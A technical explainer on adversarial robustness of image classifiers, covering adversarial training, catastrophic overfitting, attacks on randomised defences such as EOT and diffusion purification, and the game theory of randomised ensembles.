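Researchers now expect a trained network to withstand attacks stronger than the one used in training. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network does fairly well by this standard. Its accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, and is less than two points lower under AutoAttack on RobustBench.

AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. The resulting network kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. An attack adapted to the added operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

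For small networks, robust accuracy can be computed exactly instead of estimated with an attack. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3, one on PGD inputs and the other on one-step inputs, then used an exact solver to compute each network's robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The exact values were 96.7% for the PGD-trained network and 96.8% for the other, compared with 97.66% and 97.53% under a PGD attack. The training had therefore made both networks robust at this smaller budget, and the attack had overestimated their robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. At a budget of 0.3, the exact problem was too large to solve.

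### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs only two gradients per input, but it can fail abruptly. A network may become steadily more robust for much of its training, and then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a couple of passes through the data, even though it still resists the FGSM attack used in training. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. Unlike ordinary overfitting, it affects the training images as well as new ones.

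They found that a random starting point could prevent the collapse. Their method draws a random change between −ε and ε for each pixel value, takes one sign step of size α from there, and clips the result back into the budget. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starts. The second column is calculated from the method, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

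| Start and step size | Average change to a value | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random, 8/255 | 6/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random, 10/255 | 6.9/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random, 16/255 | 8/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The start does not need to be random. Beginning with the perturbation left over from the previous batch gave 42.37%.

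In both cases where the network collapsed, the attack moved every value by exactly 8/255. A step of 16/255 crosses the whole allowed range, so clipping always leaves the value at one end. Wong and colleagues argue that the network learns to resist changes of exactly 8/255 but remains vulnerable to smaller ones. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful perturbations did contain more intermediate values than those for a robust network.

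In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue instead that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller, and that it doesn't prevent collapse at larger budgets. The calculated averages in the table also fit this explanation, since both collapses occur at the largest average change.

An MNIST experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests that the variety of the perturbations used in training matters as well as their size. They trained networks with R+FGSM, which changes each pixel by either zero or ε, so the average change is only half of ε. Over ten runs, robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have failed badly. A uniform random start with a full-size step gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one point, even though its perturbations are larger on average.

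Both explanations depend on the loss becoming strongly curved around the training images, as Tramèr and colleagues had already found in their Inception v3 network. Training on FGSM inputs lowers the loss only at the point that FGSM reaches, and the network can achieve this by masking its gradient instead of becoming robust.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion discourage this curvature directly, by adding a penalty when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have different directions. At a budget of 8/255, the penalty makes little difference to robust accuracy. RobustBench lists their network at 43.93% and the one from Wong's group at 43.21%, and the penalised network is 3.5 points less accurate without an attack. The penalty is more useful at larger budgets, where a random start is not enough.

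A simpler remedy is to run a short PGD attack on one batch after each pass through the data, and to stop training when accuracy under the attack suddenly falls. This recovered 38.86% robust accuracy for the first row of the table and 40.38% for the last. Accuracy without an attack was only about 71% because training ended early.

Training with randomly started attacks is still sensitive to the training settings. In the CIFAR-10 tests, steps longer than 11/255 caused a collapse, and Wong and colleagues warn that the learning-rate schedule or the number of passes can also make a collapse more likely.

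"Fast is better than free: Revisiting adversarial training" concludes that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, but its best one-step version reached 46.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.69% for seven-step PGD using the same faster training techniques. One-step training took 12 minutes instead of 69, so it is a good choice when computation is scarce.

### Larger networks and synthetic images

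In April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) had 73.71% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 93.68% without an attack. Mądry's network had 44.04% and 87.14%, respectively. On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the most robust network listed had 59.68% accuracy under attack and 78.62% without an attack. Better results may exist elsewhere, since the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024.

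Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from extra training images, most of them synthetic. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a generative model can produce millions more. The table compares leaderboard entries that all use the 70-layer WideResNet-70-16 architecture.

| Extra training images | Year | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
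| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The last entry beats the one above it with half as many synthetic images, which suggests that the quality of the images matters as well as their number. But the training methods also differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of the images.

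Larger networks also improve robust accuracy. In three RobustBench entries from a single 2021 paper, all using 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy is 58.50% for an 18-layer network, 63.38% for a 28-layer one and 66.10% for a 70-layer one. The current leader uses both a larger network (94 layers) and more synthetic images (300 million).

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 RobustBench networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. At the ℓ∞ budgets above, the robust networks were less accurate on unattacked images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's, the average gap was 17.5 points.

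These averages are approximate. Bunzel took the reference accuracies from published sources, and about half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. Limiting the CIFAR-100 comparison to exact matches reduces the gap to 14.0 points. But many robust networks were trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so adversarial training itself may lower accuracy by more than the gap indicates.

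Accuracy on unattacked images drops less for the best CIFAR-10 networks. The current RobustBench leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than the benchmark's ordinary 28-layer network, although the leader is much larger and was trained on far more images. It is 5.8 points behind the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5%. Progress has been slower on CIFAR-100, where the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network with 75.22% accuracy on unattacked images.

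### Robustness to other changes

Training against one norm gives limited protection against another. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the usual one for CIFAR-10 on the leaderboard, lets an attacker change a single input value by 0.5. That is about 16 times the change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so training only at that ℓ∞ budget never includes a change that large.

Adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget can produce a linear classifier with poor ℓ2 robustness. Suppose the first input value is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 100 further values are 0.2 for the first class and −0.2 for the second. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can reverse the signs of all the weaker values but not the first. Adversarial training therefore gives the weaker values zero weight, which puts the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the inputs. A classifier that weights every value in proportion to its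 size has an ℓ2 distance of √5, or about 2.24, but its ℓ∞ distance is only 5/21, or about 0.24, which is less than the budget.

The same example suggests why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unattacked inputs. If the first value were noisy, the other 100 would help identify the class, but the adversarially trained classifier ignores them.

Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are changed by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, they report that adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of image corruption. One ℓ∞-trained network on their corruption leaderboard has 82.82% accuracy, compared with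 73.46% for the ordinary network.

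## Attacking a model that randomises its computation

Many defences add randomness each time the network processes an input, unlike adversarial training, which changes the weights before any attack. An attacker who knows every weight may still not know exactly which function the network will apply to the next input.

A randomised network f_θ makes a fresh random draw of θ for every query, so a perturbation has some probability of causing an error. Some defenders use the output from a single draw, and others take a majority vote or an average over many draws.

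### Where the randomness goes

*Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) lists three places where defenders add randomness: the input, the intermediate activations and the weights. Defenders can also add it through purification or changes to the output scores.

- **Input:** Xie's group proposed resizing and padding each image at random, and later used the same idea to help attacks transfer. BaRT applies a series of up to 25 transformations, such as blurs, noise and colour shifts, with random settings.
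- **Activations:** Stochastic activation pruning sets some activations to zero at random, keeps the larger ones more often, and scales up those that remain. Parametric noise injection adds noise instead.
- **Weights:** The defender adds noise to the weights or drops some of them at random.
- **Purification:** DiffPure adds noise to the image, then runs a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise, for many small steps. An ordinary classifier labels the result.
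- **Output:** The defender alters the scores after the network has computed them.

Noise used only in training leaves the finished classifier deterministic, so an attacker can treat it like any other deterministic one. Omidi's group, for example, lowered a graphics card's voltage during training, which caused small arithmetic errors, but ran the finished network at normal voltage.

### Why a perturbation can fail on the next draw

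Suppose an attacker may change two pixels by up to 0.1 each, and the classifier's margin is

0.06 − 3θδ₁ − δ₂,

where θ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the attacker computes the gradient on a draw with θ = 1, FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The margin is −0.34 if the next query also draws θ = 1, but 0.26 if it draws θ = −1, so the attack fails half the time.

The gradient for the first pixel averages to zero over the two draws, so the attacker changes only the second pixel, and the margin is −0.04 for either draw. In a single draw, the first pixel has the larger gradient, but that gradient depends on θ. The perturbation works for both draws because it follows the smaller component of the gradient that they share.

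### The EOT gradient and its error

Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for perturbations that work across draws by following the gradient of the average loss. The attacker estimates it from n independent draws:

ĝ = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(f_θⱼ(x), y).

The rest of PGD stays the same. An attack with k steps and n draws per step computes kn gradients in each run.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If one coordinate of the gradient has standard deviation σ across draws, the sum of n independent draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is therefore σ/√n, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

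An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Suppose one coordinate of the gradient is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The average of n draws has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Draws averaged | Standard error | Sign is right | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 8% |
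| 5 | 0.45 | 59% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The last column gives the expected rise in the linearised loss as a share of the rise from a step with every sign correct, assuming every pixel in the image has these statistics. If each sign has a 54% chance of being correct, the share is 54 − 46 = 8%. The sign from a single draw is unreliable for any one pixel, but over thousands of pixels the slight majority of correct signs still raises the loss.

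### Averaging losses or averaging probabilities

EOT averages the loss over draws. An attacker could instead average the predicted probabilities and then compute the loss, which gives a different objective. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another. The average loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204, while the loss of the average probability is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

The gradients differ too. With two classes, the gradient of −log p is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. The average loss therefore gives the two draws weights of 0.1 and 0.9, with the larger weight on the draw that the classifier already gets wrong. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the margin. This factor is 0.09 for both draws, so the loss of the average probability weights them equally.

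Averaging probabilities over draws is the natural choice against a defender who also averages them before answering. If the defender answers each query with a single draw, neither the loss of the averaged probabilities nor the average loss exactly measures how often the answer is wrong. The two objectives are the same when the attacker uses only one draw per step, and successive steps with fresh draws then follow the gradient of the average loss.

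### Plain PGD also averages the noise

PGD with one draw per step can average out the randomness across steps. For the same coordinate as before, suppose the attacker takes 100 short sign steps, each with a fresh draw, and the average gradient barely changes. Each step goes in the right direction with probability 0.54. The expected net movement is eight steps in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about ten, so the pixel's net movement is in that direction about 79% of the time.

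Averaging 100 gradients before taking the sign gives the correct sign 84% of the time. This is more accurate than taking separate sign steps with the same total number of gradients, because the separate steps discard the size of each gradient. But separate steps can respond to changes in the average gradient as the image moves.

This works only if the steps are short. With a step size of ε/2, a pixel can reach the edge of its allowed range in two steps. Projection then discards any further movement in that direction, and the final position depends mostly on the last few draws.

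Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), tested whether attackers needed EOT. One of their defences rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image, an attack using ten steps with five draws each succeeded on 100% of images, as did one using 50 steps with one draw each. The targeted versions of both attacks succeeded on 99.0%.

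They then reran earlier adaptive attacks on published defences without EOT, changing only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Guo's group: image transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
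| Roth's group: a statistical test for attacked images | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The attacks on random resizing and activation pruning come from the study by Athalye and colleagues, who defeated most of the defences they examined. Both defences fail completely with or without EOT. The attack on random resizing needed 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 in the original evaluation. The original evaluation may have used far more draws than it needed, so this 150-fold difference does not show how much computation EOT wastes.

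EOT does help when there is more noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws each and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. An evaluator should therefore try several ways of dividing the gradients between steps and draws.

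### Robustness against invariance

Large amounts of noise also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The usual remedy is to train the network on inputs that have gone through the same random process. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection the noise provided.

Their argument starts from the extreme case of a classifier F that is invariant to its random transformations, meaning that F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every draw θ. The defended classifier then always gives the same output as the undefended one, so any perturbation that fools F also fools the defence. The random transformations can therefore protect F only if they sometimes change its output.

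Less extreme cases can be studied in a problem with one input value, x, and two equally common classes, −1 and 1. The inputs in each class are normally distributed around the class label with variance 1. The best classifier outputs the sign of x. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance σ², which shifts both classes to the right.

The classifier is not adapted to the shift at first, but training then moves its boundary from 0 to 1 to match. Finally, a majority vote over many draws cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier. The table applies the formulas to an attack budget of 0.5 and σ = 1.

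| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which includes only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. On that measure, the defence helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier becomes invariant. They prove that this always happens in their setting as the boundary moves and the number of votes grows.

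The trade-off disappears in the last column, which counts all inputs. The noise lowers robust accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%, and making the classifier invariant raises it again. The noise moves one class away from the boundary and the other onto it. The classifier then gets many inputs from the second class wrong before any attack, so the third column leaves them out. This supports the conclusion by Gao's group that the apparent robustness comes from errors the defence introduces.

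The proof makes the strong assumptions that the input is a single value, the distributions are normal, the noise is additive with an average shift the classifier can learn to undo, and the attacker knows the noise distribution. It does not rule out a defence in which different random draws rely on unrelated evidence, with each draw's evidence sufficient to classify the input. The paper suggests that speech recognition might allow this, since a keyword leaves traces in several frequency bands.

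Experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, agree with the theory. The researchers defended a ResNet-34 with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, targeted attacks nearly always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

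### Diffusion purification

DiffPure is harder to evaluate because the attacker has to differentiate through a long random computation. The chain rule uses intermediate results from every denoising step, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. The attacker can store only the image at each step and recompute the rest, but that takes more time. Fixing the random draws removes the sampling noise, but the attacker still has to differentiate through every step.

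*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* quotes a robust accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, under a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. *DRIFT* (2025) tested DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255, in front of two classifiers.

| Attack on DiffPure | ResNet-v2 | DeiT-S, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.79% | 73.63% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 65.43% | 61.55% |
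| AutoAttack with EOT | 40.93% | 43.18% |
| PGD with EOT | 36.43% | 37.55% |

With the ResNet, accuracy fell by only two points when the attacker ignored the purification, and by 31 points when the attacker used EOT. Only the attack changed within the table, so the fall there measures a correction. The datasets and budgets differ between the two papers, so the fall from 71% to 36% between them can't be used in the same way.

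Even 36.43% may be too high. The researchers' hardware lacked the memory to compute full gradients through the diffusion process while also using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and EOT. PGD also did better than AutoAttack, which is usually stronger, so at least one of the attacks was not working as well as it could.

The time an attack takes encourages weak evaluations. In the same paper's tests, DiffPure took up to 17 seconds to process an image. At that speed, an attack with 40 steps and 20 draws per step would need nearly four hours per image for the forward passes alone.

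### Judging recent claims

The defence in *DRIFT* places four small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier. Training penalises the filters when their gradients point in similar directions, so that a perturbation computed through one filter is less likely to work through another. On a ResNet-v2 at 4/255, the defended network kept 53.78% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with EOT, compared with 3.70% for a version trained without the penalties.

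This large gain could mean that few perturbations fool all the filters, or that the disagreement between gradients made the attack less effective at finding them. The other results give some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. VMI-FGSM, an iterative attack computed on the bare classifier without knowledge of the filters, left 53.44%. An attacker who knows about the filters should do clearly better, but PGD with EOT did not.

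The paper also emphasises an accuracy of 60.19% against an attack that adds BPDA. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA weakens the attack by replacing a correct gradient with an approximate one. Accuracy fell to 50.12% under AutoAttack with EOT and the correct gradient, which is the better estimate of robustness. The paper gives the number of steps for its main results but not the number of random draws, so readers cannot judge how noisy the gradients were.

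A September 2026 preprint, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reports a higher figure without adversarial training. Its CIFAR-10 network is made of coupled oscillators, units that start in random states and repeatedly adjust them towards those of their neighbours. The network is first trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. Its accuracy is 86.81% without an attack, and the table shows its accuracy under attack at 8/255.

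| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised defences, 20 draws per step | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per step | 76.10% |
| PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59% |

The PGD attack used up to 100 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 gradients per image. Five draws per step appear to be enough, because a 100-step run uses 500 draws in total and its short steps average over them. Using 20 draws per step gave almost the same result. Accuracy was also levelling off as the number of steps grew, falling from 77.90% at 20 steps to 76.51% at 50 and 76.10% at 100. More draws or steps of the same kind would therefore probably not lower it much.

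The transferred attack is stronger evidence of a problem. It used no gradients from the defended network, yet it left accuracy 5.5 points lower than PGD with full access did. It was also more effective at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where it left accuracy at 78.52%, compared with 82.11% for the white-box attack. The white-box attacks must have missed many perturbations within the budget. According to the preprint, stronger adaptive attacks may lower its figures.

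The network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most about 70.6%, not 76%. Counting an image as robust only if it survives both the transferred and white-box attacks would probably lower this bound further. The network is less robust than the two leading adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, which scored 73.71% and 75.28% under the standard AutoAttack, though 76% would have put it above both.

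The random starting states may not be what stops the attacks. When each oscillator had four dimensions instead of two, robust accuracy fell to 0.03%, even though the starting states were still random. In exploratory runs, one deterministic version balanced ordinary and robust accuracy better than its random counterpart. Testing the deterministic version with the standard AutoAttack and several losses would separate the effect of the randomness from that of the oscillators.

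A defender can also average over a fixed set of transformations instead of random ones. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, undoes the shifts in the features and averages them. With a limit of one pixel in each direction, this takes nine passes through the network. Because the set of shifts is fixed, an attacker can compute the exact gradient without EOT.

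Adding this defence to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised its robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.37% to 55.17% when the attacker ignored the shifts, but only to 52.39% when the attacker used the gradients from every pass. Even 52.39% overestimates the defended network's robustness, because AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 49.78%, compared with 44.11% for the original network.

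### Attackers who see only scores

Noise hinders an attacker more if they can send queries but not compute gradients. Such an attacker changes the image slightly and checks whether the correct class's lead has shrunk. The change in the lead is usually small, so even modest noise can hide it.

Suppose a change to the input lowers the margin by 0.01, and the noise in each reported margin has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single queries has a standard deviation of about 0.07. To reduce this to 0.01, the attacker must average 50 queries at each point. The comparison then takes 100 queries instead of two, and is still wrong 16% of the time.

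In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all the scores by a random positive number before reporting them. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class never changes, but the gaps between the scores vary from query to query. They compared this with other kinds of noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The numbers in brackets are the average queries per successful attack.

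| Defence | Change in accuracy | Success of Square Attack | Success of SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% (115) | 100% (213) |
| Noise on the input | −3.44 points | 79.02% (538) | 60.27% (859) |
| Noise on the features | −0.64 points | 70.94% (668) | 45.12% (1,306) |
| Noise on the scores | −0.44 points | 66.19% (500) | 43.12% (870) |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | none | 59.85% (735) | 18.83% (1,305) |
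| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | none | 43.05% (92) | 17.85% (979) |

(SignHunter estimates only the sign of each part of the gradient.) The low average of 92 queries in the last row covers only the successes, so it suggests that Square Attack usually succeeded early or not at all, rather than that the attack was easy.

Averaging over repeated queries weakens the defence. When Square Attack averaged 100 queries for each candidate image, its success rate against random scaling rose to between 72% and 74%, with more than 2,000 queries per success. Too much averaging can also lower the attack's success rate. Against a weaker version of the input noise, the rate fell from 97% with 25 queries per candidate to 84% with 100, probably because the query limit left fewer candidates to try.

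Dashtbani and colleagues tried no other adaptive attack on random scaling. They tested a rival defence, AAA, more thoroughly. AAA reshapes the reported scores by a fixed rule so that attackers search in the wrong direction. Reversing the search direction whenever the attack stopped making progress raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.80% to 81.42%.

An equally specific attack on random scaling seems possible. Multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change the DLR loss, which Croce and Hein designed for white-box attacks. In the threat model that Dashtbani's group use, the service returns the scaled scores, so an attacker could compute the DLR loss exactly from a single query. If the service returned only rounded probabilities, a large multiplier could still destroy the information needed to compute it.

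Dashtbani's group acknowledge that random scaling offers little protection against attacks that use only the predicted label, because the scaling never changes that label. Those attacks usually need many more queries. A white-box attacker can ignore the scaling and attack the original network.

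## Choosing a classifier at random

A randomised ensemble is a finite set of classifiers with a probability attached to each. For every query, the defender draws one member and returns its answer. This takes one pass through one network, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs every member and combines their scores. The defender hopes that a perturbation that fools one member will fail on the others.

Take one input value u and two classifiers with scores

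f₁ = u + 1 and f₂ = −u + 1.

The input is u = 0 and its correct class is positive, so both classifiers are right. Suppose the attacker can change u by up to 1.1. Moving u to −1.1 makes f₁ wrong and moving it to 1.1 makes f₂ wrong, so neither classifier is robust alone. But no value of u makes both wrong, because f₁ is wrong only below −1 and f₂ only above 1. A defender who picks one of the two with equal probability is therefore wrong at most half the time.

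A deterministic classifier that adds the two scores does even better here. It is never wrong, because f₁ + f₂ is 2 for every u.

The same cancellation can make an attack on the mixture fail. The average of the two margins is 1 everywhere, so its gradient is zero. An attack that follows this gradient, as EOT does when applied to the margin, never leaves u = 0 and finds no errors, although a move in either direction could succeed half the time.

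### The order of moves

Researchers treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In the standard version:

1. The defender chooses the classifiers and their probabilities.
2. The attacker, who knows both, chooses a perturbation for each input.
3. The defender draws a member, which answers the query.

The defender wants the lowest adversarial risk, which is the average over inputs of

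max Pr(the drawn member is wrong at x + δ), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The maximum stands outside the probability because the attacker commits before the draw. If the attacker could see the draw first, each member would face its own worst perturbation, and mixing would bring no benefit over the average member. (This risk counts one attempt per input. An attacker who can try again has better odds.)

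*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and are negative. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, and these are positive. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels inputs positive only to the left of −½, another does so only to the right of ½, and each has an adversarial risk of 1.

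An even mixture of the two classifiers has a risk of ¾. The attacker moves every positive input to 0, where both classifiers output "negative". The attacker can move an input that starts at 0 to −1 or 1, but either move fools only one of the classifiers.

If the attacker had to announce a fixed rule first, such as moving every 0 to 1, the defender could reply with the left-hand classifier alone and cut the risk to ½. The attacker can prevent this by tossing a coin to choose the direction. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, if both sides may randomise, the lowest risk the defender can approach equals the highest risk the attacker can force, so the order of moves does not matter. An attacker who moves second gains nothing from randomising, because some fixed perturbation of each input is the best reply to a known mixture.

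### The argument for mixing and its conditions

The best-known argument for randomised ensembles comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They study classification with two classes and an attacker who incurs a penalty for moving inputs. In one version, the penalty for each input moved is λ, a number between 0 and 1. In another, it grows with the distance moved. They justify the penalty by the attacker's limited computation and the risk of detection.

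With such a penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is stable. The attacker moves inputs across the boundary if they are close enough and leaves the rest alone. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels in the strips beside the boundary, which defeats that attack. The attacker then switches to a new one, and the cycle continues.

Pinot and colleagues then mix any classifier h₁ with h₂, the defender's best response to the attack on h₁. They prove that the mixture has a strictly lower risk than h₁, after subtracting the attacker's penalties, if the probability α of drawing h₁ is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

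Suppose λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9. When h₁ is the only classifier, fooling it gives the attacker a net gain of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The same attack on the mixture gives only 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The mixture also has new weak points, where only h₂ can be fooled. Attacking one of these would raise the probability of error by 0.1 but incur a penalty of 0.2, so the attacker does not attack them.

The result depends on the penalty λ for perturbing an input. As λ falls to zero, 1 − λ rises to 1 and no value of α satisfies the condition. Standard robustness tests do not penalize perturbations within the budget, so the theorem does not apply to them.

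### Average risk minus the matching-penny gap

For an attacker who pays nothing, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, work out exactly how much a mixture gains:

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching-penny gap.

The gap at an input is the total probability of the members that the attacker can fool separately, minus the greatest total probability of members that a single perturbation can fool at once. In the opening example it is 1 − ½ = ½. It is named after matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who must openly commit to heads or tails always loses to a good opponent, but wins half the time by committing to a coin toss instead.

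The gap is zero if the members' boundaries are parallel, because any perturbation that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe infinitely many linear classifiers around one input, each fooled by exactly one perturbation that fools none of the others. Every member has a risk of 1, but a mixture spread evenly over them has a risk of 0.

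Their main example has four inputs with two values each and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The two members are

f₁ = 0.825a + 0.565b + 0.537 and f₂ = −0.825a + 0.565b + 0.537,

where (a, b) is the input and a positive score means the positive class. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the size of a score is the distance to the boundary.

| Input | Class | Share of data | f₁ | f₂ | Worst error rate of an even mixture |
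|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | 1/2 | safe | safe | 0 |
| (−2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | safe | wrong | 1/2 |
| (2.7, 1.1) | negative | 1/6 | wrong | safe | 1/2 |
| (0, −2) | negative | 1/6 | vulnerable | vulnerable | 1/2 |

Each member has a risk of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, while the mixture has a risk of 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4. The difference comes from the last input. It is 0.59 from each boundary, so the attacker can cross either one, but would have to move it up by 1.05 to cross both. The gap at this input is 1/2, which contributes 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 to the average, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4.

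No linear classifier has a risk below 1/3. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that none can protect the positive input (0, 1), the negative input (0, −2) and one of the two upper negative inputs at once. A linear classifier also cannot protect (0, 1) and both upper negative inputs, because the midpoint of those two is (0, 1.1), which is 0.1 from the positive input. It must therefore fail to protect either the positive input, which adds 1/2 to the risk, or two negative ones.

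A positive gap does not guarantee that mixing helps, because the members' average risk may be well above the risk of the best member. For two members with risks η₁ and η₂, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. Mixing helps if and only if

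P > |η₁ − η₂|.

An even mixture is then best, with risk ½(η₁ + η₂ − P). Otherwise the defender should use the better member alone. Uneven weights such as 0.9 and 0.1 are never the only optimum. More generally, if the members have risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ …, no mixture has a risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on.

### A deterministic classifier that does as well

With two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that the mixture outputs "positive" at x. For each threshold α between 0 and 1, define a classifier that outputs "positive" whenever h(x) > α. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, for a finite mixture, the average adversarial risk of these classifiers over all thresholds equals the adversarial risk of the mixture. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so at least one of these classifiers does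 no worse than the mixture.

The risks are equal because a single perturbation is the best attack on all the thresholds at once, which leaves no matching-penny gap between them. For example, if the highest value of h within the budget around a negative input is 0.7, the mixture is wrong with probability 0.7 at that point. The same point fools every threshold classifier with α below 0.7, and no perturbation within the budget fools the others, so a threshold drawn at random is also wrong 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to positive inputs, except that the attacker looks for the lowest value of h.

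In the four-input example there are two threshold rules:

- **Positive if either member says so.** This rule gets both upper negative inputs wrong and can be fooled at (0, −2), so its risk is 1/2.
- **Positive only if both members say so.** This rule is safe on all four inputs, so its risk is 0.

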